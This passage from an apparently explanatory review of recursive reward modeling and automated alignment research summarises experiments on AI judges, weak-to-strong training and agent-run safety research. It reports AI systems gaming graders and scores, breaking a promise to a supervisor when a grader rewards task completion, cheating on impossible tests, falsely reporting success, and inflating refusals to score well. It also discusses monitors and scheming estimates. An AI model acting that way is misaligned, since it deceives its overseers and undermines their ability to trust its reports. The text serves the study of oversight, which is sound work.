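| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

In 10 of 12 comparisons, people were more accurate than the AI outputs from the stage just before theirs. They led by about 5 points on average when they read answers or first-order critiques, but by only 2 points when they read second-order critiques. With second-order critiques, their own accuracy also fell in three of the four settings, though only by a few questions each time. The result is therefore encouraging for one or two levels of AI critique but provides little support for a third.

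Adding more rounds of critique helped little when no people were involved. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters nearly always gave the right answer when both of the answers it read were right, but did so only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. When one was right and the other wrong, it chose correctly 56% of the time as a first-order critic and 52% as a third-order one, barely better than chance. A smaller Gemma model gave the right answer after reading two wrong ones 14% of the time at the first stage and 3% at the third. These critics mostly passed on whatever the previous stage had agreed on, including its mistakes. Both models are old and small by the standards of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

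### Models that grade their own work

Wen's team repeated the evaluation but trained nothing on the verdicts. Researchers at Meta and New York University had earlier done the reverse, training a model over several rounds with hardly any human evaluation. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, gave one model the jobs of both author and judge. They started with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer, which they had checked against human rankings. A round of self-grading then went like this:

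1. The model writes four answers to each of several thousand new prompts.
2. The same model scores each answer out of five. It does this three times, and the software averages the scores.
3. The best and worst answers to each prompt form a pair, and the model trains to prefer the best. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), learns from such pairs without a separate reward model.

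| | Human examples only | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The second row is the most interesting for RRM because the model became a slightly better judge without new examples of judging. Its disagreement with people fell by 1.7 percentage points in the first round and 1.3 in the second. Two rounds are far too few to fit a curve, but if each improvement were about three-quarters of the one before, disagreement would level off at around 14%.

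The third row is less encouraging, because AI judges tend to favour long answers and some of the rising win rate may come from length alone. In a small blind test, the researchers compared answers to 50 prompts themselves and also found later versions better. Mathematics and logical reasoning hardly improved, and Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to saturate.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to keep the judge improving by adding a third role, the *meta-judge*. In this role, the model compares two of its own judgements of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. The model also trains on these choices. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with some initial training on human rankings. To control for length, they chose the shortest answer among those with similar high scores.

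| Win rate adjusted for length | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Meta-rewarding | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The original model scored 22.9%. Self-rewarding had nearly stalled by the fourth round, while meta-rewarding was still gaining. But the researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, because the meta-judge had developed a strong bias toward higher scores. When two judgements gave different scores, it picked the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Higher scores may sometimes be more accurate, but surely not 98% of the time. The judge learned from these choices, and its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left it little room to separate good answers from very good ones. Its agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the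 gain didn't last.

The added level of checking appears to have made one particular flaw much worse, even while the model's answers improved by the main measure. That level had no human input of its own, so nothing outside the model corrected its bias toward high scores.

Other attempts stopped improving sooner. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), win rates dropped in the third round for both a new method and a version in which the model judged itself. On one of the two base models, the self-judging version's win rate fell from 21.8% to 16.9%. The researchers suspected that reusing the same prompts in every round was part of the cause.

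### Training the judge along with the model

More recent work suggests that progress stalls partly because the judge isn't trained along with the other models. In *J-Zero* (2026), one model sets problems, another solves them and a third judges the solutions, with no outside training data. When all three trained together, performance kept improving for ten rounds. With a frozen judge, performance improved at the same rate for three rounds and then levelled off. It ended 1.7 points lower on problems with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on the others, which are closer to the tasks RRM is meant for. The models had at most 8 billion parameters.

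*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a robotics experiment in which researchers refitted a reward model to a robot arm's own attempts between two rounds of training. Success rose from 64% to 84% on one task and from 60% to 86% on another, 8 to 12 percentage points better than with a fixed reward model.

In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025), the model that wrote problems learned to exploit an untrained grader instead of writing better problems. Training the grader as well greatly reduced this, but progress still flattened after several rounds, apparently because the grader had reached the limit of what it could verify. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* adds that a grader and a model that adapt to each other may settle on a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

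Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows how far the judge's opinion and the truth can drift apart. A model trained on its own verdicts about school maths problems, without seeing the correct answers. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Let $p$ be the pass rate and $c$ the share of correct answers. Since a pass rate can't exceed 1, the gap between them obeys

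$$p - c \le 1 - c$$

The limit here is 80 points, and training reached 74. The formula implies that this kind of failure can be largest on tasks the model usually gets wrong. Zhou had suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning, which explains the low accuracy, so the number isn't typical of current systems.

The wrong answers also fooled other judges. A panel of models from three different families, all of which had to approve an answer, still accepted 55% of the wrong ones. Using stronger judges or training against the whole panel didn't solve the problem. A reward designed so that the displayed answer couldn't influence the judge kept false approvals at zero throughout.

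Human labels can reveal an AI judge's errors, but only on the kind of work they cover. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge until it matched human labels exactly in 80% of cases on 15 code directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched them in 52%. The judge also favored certain keywords, so the program that improved the agents' instructions began to wrap every explanation in a standard paragraph full of them.

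### Refreshing a weak grader with expert feedback

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, kept an expert involved in every round. They assumed that the expert can judge the work well but has time for only a small part of it, so a weaker model has to do most of the grading. Their prompting method works like this:

1. The model trains for 50 steps on scores from the weak grader.
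2. The expert scores about 100 new outputs. If these scores haven't dropped noticeably, training continues.
3. Once they do drop, over-optimization has set in. Training stops, and the expert writes detailed assessments of new outputs.
4. A strong model turns some of these into several candidate rubrics, which are written guidelines for grading. The three that agree best with the expert become the weak grader's new instructions, and training resumes.

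The other method fine-tunes the grader on the expert's written assessments, using a new batch at fixed intervals. In both methods, the expert was Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5, which is stronger than the models in training, and no human graded anything. Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the first experiment for an alignment research proposal. Each weak grader came from the same model as the writer it graded.

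The table gives the performance gap recovered, where 100% matches the performance of a model trained directly on the order of 100,000 expert scores. The numbers in brackets show how many times fewer expert assessments each method needed.

| Grader | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updated through prompts | Up to 35% (50 times) | About 35% (30 times) |
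| Fine-tuned on less feedback | About 80% (up to 20 times) | 100% (10 times) |
| Fine-tuned on more feedback | 100% (3 times) | 100% |

At 15 minutes per assessment, a human expert would need 750 hours for the roughly 3,000 assessments the prompting method used, compared with 25,000 hours for 100,000. Fine-tuning takes more expert time than prompting but still saves a lot. The written feedback was essential. When the grader learned only from the expert's numerical scores, the story writer over-optimized within 200 steps in every round.

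Prompting helped once at most. After the first new rubric, further updates brought little or no gain for Qwen, and for Haiku the updated rubrics did no better than the original instructions. To see why, consider what the writer learns from. It produces several drafts for the same prompt, and each draft's *advantage* is its score minus the average score. Training makes drafts with a positive advantage more likely. The expert's average score therefore changes by roughly

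$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{expert}} \times A_{\text{grader}}\right]$$

where $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's score for a draft, $A_{\text{grader}}$ is its advantage according to the weak grader, and $\eta$ is the size of the training step. The following example uses invented numbers for four equally likely drafts.

| Draft | Expert's score | Advantage, grader mostly right | Advantage, grader exploited |
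|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | +2 | −1 |
| B | 60 | +1 | +1 |
| C | 50 | −1 | −2 |
| D | 40 | −2 | +2 |
| Average of score × advantage | | +17.5 | −7.5 |

Training with the first set of advantages improves the work in the expert's judgement, but training with the second makes it worse because the grader ranks highest what the expert ranks lowest.

After training, the writer produces more of the drafts that the weak grader overrates. Ye and Benton measured how well the grader agreed with the expert on Qwen's stories before training and again after 350 training steps, a round of new feedback and a new rubric. Agreement generally stayed below its starting level. They concluded that instructions correct the grader less and less effectively once a model has trained against it. By then the grader also gave nearly full marks to most drafts, so the scores differed too little to learn much from. Fine-tuning,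 which changes the grader's parameters, produced graders that held up much better.

This is good evidence for Leike and colleagues' original advice to keep collecting feedback throughout training. It doesn't test whether people can supervise work beyond their own ability, because the expert was always the most capable model involved. The improved writer also never became the next grader. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. An AI expert is also probably more consistent than a human one.

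### Judges that make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how shared blind spots affect evaluation. They started from a simple measure of shared mistakes. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of questions that two models either both get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the share expected by chance given their accuracy. Their similarity is then

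$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions by chance, since both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they match on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The measure Goel and colleagues used for their results also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each answer.

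"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" (2025) reports an experiment in which nine AI judges marked answers from 39 models as right or wrong without access to the solutions. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models deserve higher marks and are also more like the judges, so the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The correlation then fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers right and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored ten percentage points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test.

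Similarity also limits what a strong model (the student) can learn from a weaker one (the teacher). In a repeat of OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of open models and 15 tasks, students gained more when their mistakes differed from their teacher's. Training on the teachers' labels raised the students' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%. Part of the gain came from questions that the teacher got right but the student got wrong even when trained on correct labels instead. Students trained by their teachers answered 42% of these correctly, so a teacher with different strengths can pass on knowledge that the student lacks.

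For RRM, this is a reason to choose a helper from a different model family than the agent it helps to judge. That may become less effective as models become more capable. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These findings are correlations, so they don't prove that similarity causes the judges' bias. They also come from multiple-choice tests, and mistakes in long pieces of research may overlap less.

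### Overseers who trust the model

Human judges could make up for shared blind spots if they noticed when a model was wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested this in *Confirmation bias* (2025) with questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, which most participants knew little about. They told participants that the AI system was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

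In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions before and after questioning a chatbot. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by accepting all of the chatbot's answers. Half of them first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers. This group did better on questions that the chatbot got wrong, but its advantage across all questions wasn't statistically significant.

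The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

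Perhaps the most worrying result for RRM is that people didn't make good use of the lists, even though the lists contained what they needed. For each question that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought at least one item on the list was likely to steer a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues also found a less favorable explanation for part of Anthropic's 2022 result, in which people with a chatbot outscored both the chatbot and people alone. On the exam questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have done well by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the chatbot's otherwise, which works only as long as people know things the model doesn't.

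Finally, the team tried to pass human oversight on to a model. They showed GPT-3.5 a transcript of each participant's conversation and asked it to imitate that person's questioning on 72 new problems. Its usual accuracy was 75%, and the team aimed to raise this by ten points. No transcript did so, although the best reached 84.9%. That participant had held unusually long conversations, so the improvement may have come from giving the model more steps to correct itself rather than from skilful questioning.

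### Siding with the grader

Even a judge who is right may teach the wrong lesson. A model can earn high scores because it has learned what people want, or because it has learned what its grader rewards, and the two look the same whenever the grader is right. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart:

1. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents which claim that its grader rewards one behaviour while users, or the company's leadership, want the opposite.
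2. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks. If behaviour changed along with the grader's supposed preference, the model was siding with the grader.

The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The documents began with harmless questions of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The versions differed much less on conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

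The result was starker in a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and could then finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents claimed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when documents claimed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

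The late version looks more honest to anyone who sees only the last column. In RRM, it might well pass the tests at its own level and then help judge its successor. Its reports would depend on its estimate of what the evaluators reward, and further feedback might change that estimate without giving the model the goal of doing what people want. Højmark and colleagues give the same reason for doubting that more training on good behaviour will remove the problem.

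The increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. Automatic graders scored o3's work in this run, so a model trained on assisted human judgements might learn something different. Training on cheating seems to strengthen the effect. Learning to exploit faulty tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model.

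## Automated alignment research, 2025 to 2026

In the experiments with repeated rounds, AI systems mostly judged work such as exam answers and short stories. OpenAI's 2022 plan called for AI systems to do alignment research as well. Anthropic tested this in two studies in 2026, and its agents found better training methods than human researchers did. But the agents worked on problems where a benchmark can score the result, while RRM was meant for work that no benchmark can score.

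### What the plans of 2025 kept

Google DeepMind calls its scalable oversight work *amplified oversight* because it uses AI to strengthen people's ability to oversee AI. According to the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the company has one team for this work and another for automated alignment research.

Some researchers want to combine the strengths of people and AI systems, which they call human-AI complementarity. In *rater assistance*, an AI system helps a human judge, as in recursive reward modeling. *Hybridization* combines separate judgements from people and AI systems. Suppose an AI rater is confident in 70% of cases and right in 95% of those, but right in only 60% of the rest. People are right 80% of the time in both groups. The AI rater alone gets 84.5% of all cases right, and people alone get 80%. If people judge the cases where the AI rater is unsure, the total rises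 to 90.5%. This works only if the AI rater tends to be unsure in cases that people judge better, and it doesn't help with cases that people can't judge either.

Anthropic's 2025 *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* includes *recursive oversight*, which starts with an imperfect reward signal $R$, such as human approval. Developers use $R$ to train AI assistants, use the assistants to build a better signal $R'$, and then repeat the process with $R'$. The target is $R^*$, the reward that a judge who made no mistakes would give. Anthropic worries most about systematic errors, which a model can learn to exploit.

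Suppose an honest answer deserves a 6 and $R$ gives it a 6, while a persuasive wrong answer deserves a 2 and $R$ gives it an 8. If an assistant points out the mistake, $R'$ might give the wrong answer a 5. That is still three points too high, but training now favours the honest answer. The next model may then find other answers that $R'$ overrates, so the process has to correct errors faster than models find new ones.

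Recursive oversight is looser than RRM because it doesn't require a person to make the final judgement, or each helper to have a narrower task than the agent it helps to judge. Anthropic also presented its list as a "tasting menu" of open problems rather than a plan of work.

Automation was coming closer in the meantime. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that models able to do much of AI research and development were plausibly a couple of years away. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all now say that their models have contributed to their own development, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*

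### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the weak-to-strong problem that Burns and colleagues had studied at OpenAI. A model with 4 billion parameters had to learn from labels produced by a much weaker model with half a billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers is better, which is a reward model's job. Burns and colleagues had recovered little of the performance gap on this task.

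Each agent had its own workspace, where it could propose ideas, write code and train models. It sent its predictions to a server, which returned the PGR, and it shared findings with the other agents on a forum.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, after a total of 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. The true figure is probably lower, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and keep whatever did well on the test questions. They also tried to game the score in ways the researchers hadn't predicted, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

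One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.78, treats the weak teacher's labels as evidence of varying quality:

1. The strong model compares each pair of answers several times before any training, with different prompts and in both orders. This gives a first estimate of which answer is better.
2. The method estimates how reliable the teacher is on each pair, using clues such as the teacher's confidence and the stability of the strong model's own opinion.
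3. Bayes' rule combines the two into a new label.
4. The strong model trains on the new labels, and its predictions then help to improve the labels further. The method does this twice.

Suppose the strong model puts the probability that answer A is better at 80%, but the teacher prefers B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such pairs, the new label is

$$P(A) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.73$$

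and the student largely overrules the teacher. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the probability of A drops to 0.31. Like the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, the method depends on the strong model already knowing a good deal about the task.

Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. This supports the premise that judging research is easier than doing it. But they already knew from the scores which solutions worked, and a reviewer of most alignment research wouldn't.

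### From the laboratory to production

Wen and colleagues also tried two of the methods on tasks that the agents hadn't used to develop them. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human result. The other reached 0.75 on maths but worsened the results on code.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could be chance. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as the one with a PGR of 0.78. The published results therefore include no production test of the method that reached a PGR of 0.97. Wen and colleagues think the trial failed because the large model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the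 labels, perhaps because they had only asked the model for a one-letter answer.

The agents did much better when each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas but still reached almost three times the human PGR. A fixed workflow slowed them down. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the only meaningful human role had been proposing research directions. That seems too strong, since people also built the datasets, removed patterns that gave away the answers and decided how to measure success. Wen and colleagues expect designing good evaluations to become the main bottleneck.

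Anthropic chose the weak-to-strong problem partly because a general solution might let developers train agents to judge work without a clear score, such as the scoping of research projects. This would be much closer to RRM, because the evaluator would be an AI trained on imperfect judgements. Neither of the 2026 studies tried it.

### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to fix faults in models' behaviour. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy, invented facts, reward hacking and compliance with *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For each fault, the researchers picked a small open model with plenty of room to improve. The work went as follows:

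1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. An AI monitor read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Another monitor checked that the paper matched the code.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
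5. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. All five agents could see the score before their next attempt.

Like the PGR, a method's score on each benchmark is the share of a gap that it closes, but here the gap is between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 64% of the gap on two benchmarks but only 4% on a third, its overall score is 25%, whereas the ordinary average would be 44%. If it brings no improvement on one benchmark, its overall score is zero. This stops agents from getting a high overall score by doing well only on the easy benchmarks.

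Depending on the fault, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and another judges the conversation. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both roles. The trained models behaved better in almost every comparison.

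The data don't quite support the claim in Anthropic's summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The test for lost abilities was designed to catch a collapse and could miss a drop of 11 to 13 points. The trained models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops were within the margin of error, but chance alone seems unlikely to explain why all ten scores fell.

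### An uneven contest with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 proposals from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours, and the proposals covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The contest heavily favoured the agents. The human researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents reported the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The best of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good a method is. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would typically be about 8 points above the average. On three of the seven faults, every human proposal either failed the test for lost abilities or scored zero, problems the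 researchers might have fixed if they could have run the experiments.

In Anthropic's comparison on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%, but the human figure is the average of six proposals. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at only 20%.

Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison either. They suggest a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding model training, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

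The agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human proposal as in 30 runs that didn't. Giving five agents five different human ideas made their early attempts more varied but no more successful. In the April study, by contrast, different starting points helped a lot. One possible reason for the difference is that the August agents had already read a survey of the field, which may have given them enough directions to start from.

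### What the scores left out

Whether a fix works outside the test depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When agents worked on only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document take control of a model, they closed 71% of the gap on it. The same method closed 2% of the gap on another benchmark and made the model worse on a third. Three other teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark and improved on it, but the average change on benchmarks they hadn't seen was close to zero. Chen and colleagues write that it is hard to predict which benchmark will lead to a general fix, so they recommend using as many as possible.

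Even results from several benchmarks can stop being informative. Petri rates bad behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is better. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Nearly all the improvement in these audits therefore occurred between the untrained model and the middle of the leaderboard. The researchers audited only four methods for each fault. They suggest that the small models may have reached their limit, or that the gains continue too slowly for the test to detect.

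Another danger appeared in two runs, each a week long, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once, and the easiest way to score well was to make the model refuse more requests. Chen and colleagues had expected this and rejected any submission that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original model. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted submission scored 21.6. Every submission that scored higher, up to a maximum of 48.0, failed the check on refusals.

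Leike and colleagues warned in 2018 about aspects missing from an evaluation. Here the agents would have made the model less helpful if people hadn't anticipated refusals.

### A weaker model improves a stronger one

In most of these experiments a strong model improved a much weaker one. AI that supervises its successors would have to improve a stronger model, so Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to improve. Opus is slightly more capable, scoring 158 to Sonnet's 156 on the research organisation Epoch AI's index of general ability. The early version had received some alignment-related training, but not most of what Anthropic gives its released models.

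Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the researchers scored them with Petri on all ten faults together. The winning solution used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. It closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

This is an impressive result for so little data, but 65% is the best score on the same audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve. Anthropic's normal training also has to deal with problems outside these ten faults. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The o3 experiment in the previous section suggests this could matter. The two models were also very close in ability, and the experiment covered only one step, since the improved version of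 Opus didn't go on to train a successor.

### The 2018 procedure and the 2026 experiments

These experiments share RRM's aim of using one generation of AI to make the next one safer, but they divide the work differently.

| | RRM in 2018 | Anthropic's studies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the existing model does | Helps a person judge another model's work | Designs another model's training |
| Who or what judges the result | A person with AI help | An answer key in April, and benchmarks and AI auditors in August |
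| What learns from the judgements | A reward model, which then trains the agent | No reward model of human judgement. The agents read the scores and choose what to try next |
| Does a person check each level? | Yes, by comparing results throughout training | People set up the tests and inspect selected results, while AI monitors check the August agents' methods before training |
| How exploits come to light | Through fresh human judgements | Through unseen tests, limits on side effects and monitors that look for cheating |
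| What happens next | The new agent helps to judge its successor | Neither study continued to another generation |

The most important change from RRM is that Anthropic's agents produce the research, on problems chosen so that the results are easy to evaluate. In RRM, the existing model helps with evaluation because that is the hard part. The studies are therefore good evidence that AI can produce useful alignment research, but they hardly test whether people with AI help can judge research that has no score.

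A benchmark replaces the human judge only during the search. Before the agents started, people decided which faults to study, what counts as deception and which side effects to forbid, so the benchmark couldn't adapt to exploits as the Atari annotators did. The frozen reward model of 2018 had the same limitation, and new agents found loopholes in it. About 150 attempts to fix a fault give agents far fewer chances to exploit the benchmark than millions of training steps would, but the single-benchmark experiments show that even this can be enough to produce a narrow fix.

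The short papers that agents wrote about their methods come closest to assisted evaluation, because they were meant to let a person understand each method without rerunning it. The main experiments produced 1,601 of these papers, which would take about 400 hours to read at 15 minutes each. The monitors that checked them were also Claude models, and models from one family are likely to share blind spots. The monitors flagged 39 cases of cheating (2.4%), and in most of these an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

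### Carlsmith's case for automation

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, made the case for automating this research. He worries most about AI speeding up the development of more capable AI while safety research still depends on a small number of slow humans, who would run out of time unless developers held back.

Carlsmith took up Leike's goal of first building a safe automated researcher. This should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence without help, they could also build the researcher and then get its help with the rest. It might also be possible to build the researcher when building an aligned superintelligence directly is too difficult.

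The argument doesn't require people to hand over control. An automated researcher could work without interruption while people reviewed its results and stepped in only when they found a problem.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- **Number-go-up:** Did a precise measurement improve?
- **Normal science:** Do the experiments support the hypothesis, and does it make new predictions that someone can test?
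- **Conceptual research:** Is the argument right, when neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle it?

Humanity has a good record with normal science but a much weaker one with conceptual questions, such as those in philosophy. Carlsmith is therefore optimistic about automating experimental alignment research. A large amount of this research could then improve scalable oversight and other ways of evaluating conceptual work. Both of Anthropic's studies tested the easiest kind of alignment research, since they mostly involved improving a numerical score.

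Carlsmith's case depends on three conditions. People must be able to evaluate the research, including the parts that experiments can't test. They must prevent AI systems from secretly undermining it, or get good work out of them anyway. And they must set aside enough time, computing power and staff. He thinks failure on any of these is "unfortunately plausible". He is also unsure how far AI assistance can extend human judgement, and doubts that it could let ordinary online workers evaluate new research in string theory.

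He takes some comfort in evaluation problems also slowing down other research, since this gives companies good reason to solve them. But this helps less if capabilities research is easier to measure. A company can see whether a new model earns more money or solves more problems. It can also usually recover from a failed attempt, but it may not get another chance after deploying a misaligned superintelligence.

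### Errors that nobody notices

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automation could fail even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. The team, from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate. In the programme they consider, people and the current generation of agents gather evidence on whether the next generation is safe to deploy. They then use it to estimate the probability that the next agent is *scheming*, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the estimate is low enough, that agent joins the work on its successor.

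Many of the judgements behind this estimate have no clear standard, and people make systematic mistakes in them. For example, someone has to decide what to infer about a powerful model from a test on a small, harmless one. Agents trained on human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Some will be unlike any that people make. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Agents may also produce more research than people can review carefully, or rely on arguments that people can't follow. Some unreliability is already visible. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on such tasks 29%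 of the time.

Most sciences recover from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. In alignment, an overly optimistic estimate could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

The estimate can also be wrong even when every individual paper is sound. Suppose people start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the next agent is scheming rather than safe, and then ten papers show no sign of scheming. Each paper would be certain to show no sign if the agent were safe, but would have only a 50% chance of showing none if it were scheming. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

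Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and there is a 10% chance that this theory is false. If it is false, the papers would find nothing even if the agent were scheming. The probability of scheming is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1}{1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1} \approx 9\%$$

This is about 90 times higher. Another ten papers based on the same theory would hardly change it. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions, and so are the people who review their work.

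Bowkis and colleagues doubt that RRM or debate can solve this as they stand. Even after people split up an evaluation, some parts will require difficult judgements. The existing methods also have no good way to recombine the parts when their uncertainties are linked. The original RRM proposal has this gap because it left the user to combine the helpers' reports. A separate helper could look for assumptions that several reports share, but it might well make the same assumptions.

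One proposal is to study the problem on tasks where someone knows the answer. For example, non-experts could judge evidence whose parts are connected in complicated ways, and experts could check the results. Another is to have agents condense a large body of research into a few new experiments, from which other agents must be able to predict the original conclusions. People would then have much less to review.

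### Replies to the warning

Chen and colleagues respond directly to Bowkis and colleagues. They consider their own project comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a fix works. In the Anthropic blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" determines this. The paper on the same study has a narrower title and sensibly omits the word "objective", since AI models grade some of the benchmarks and people designed all of them.

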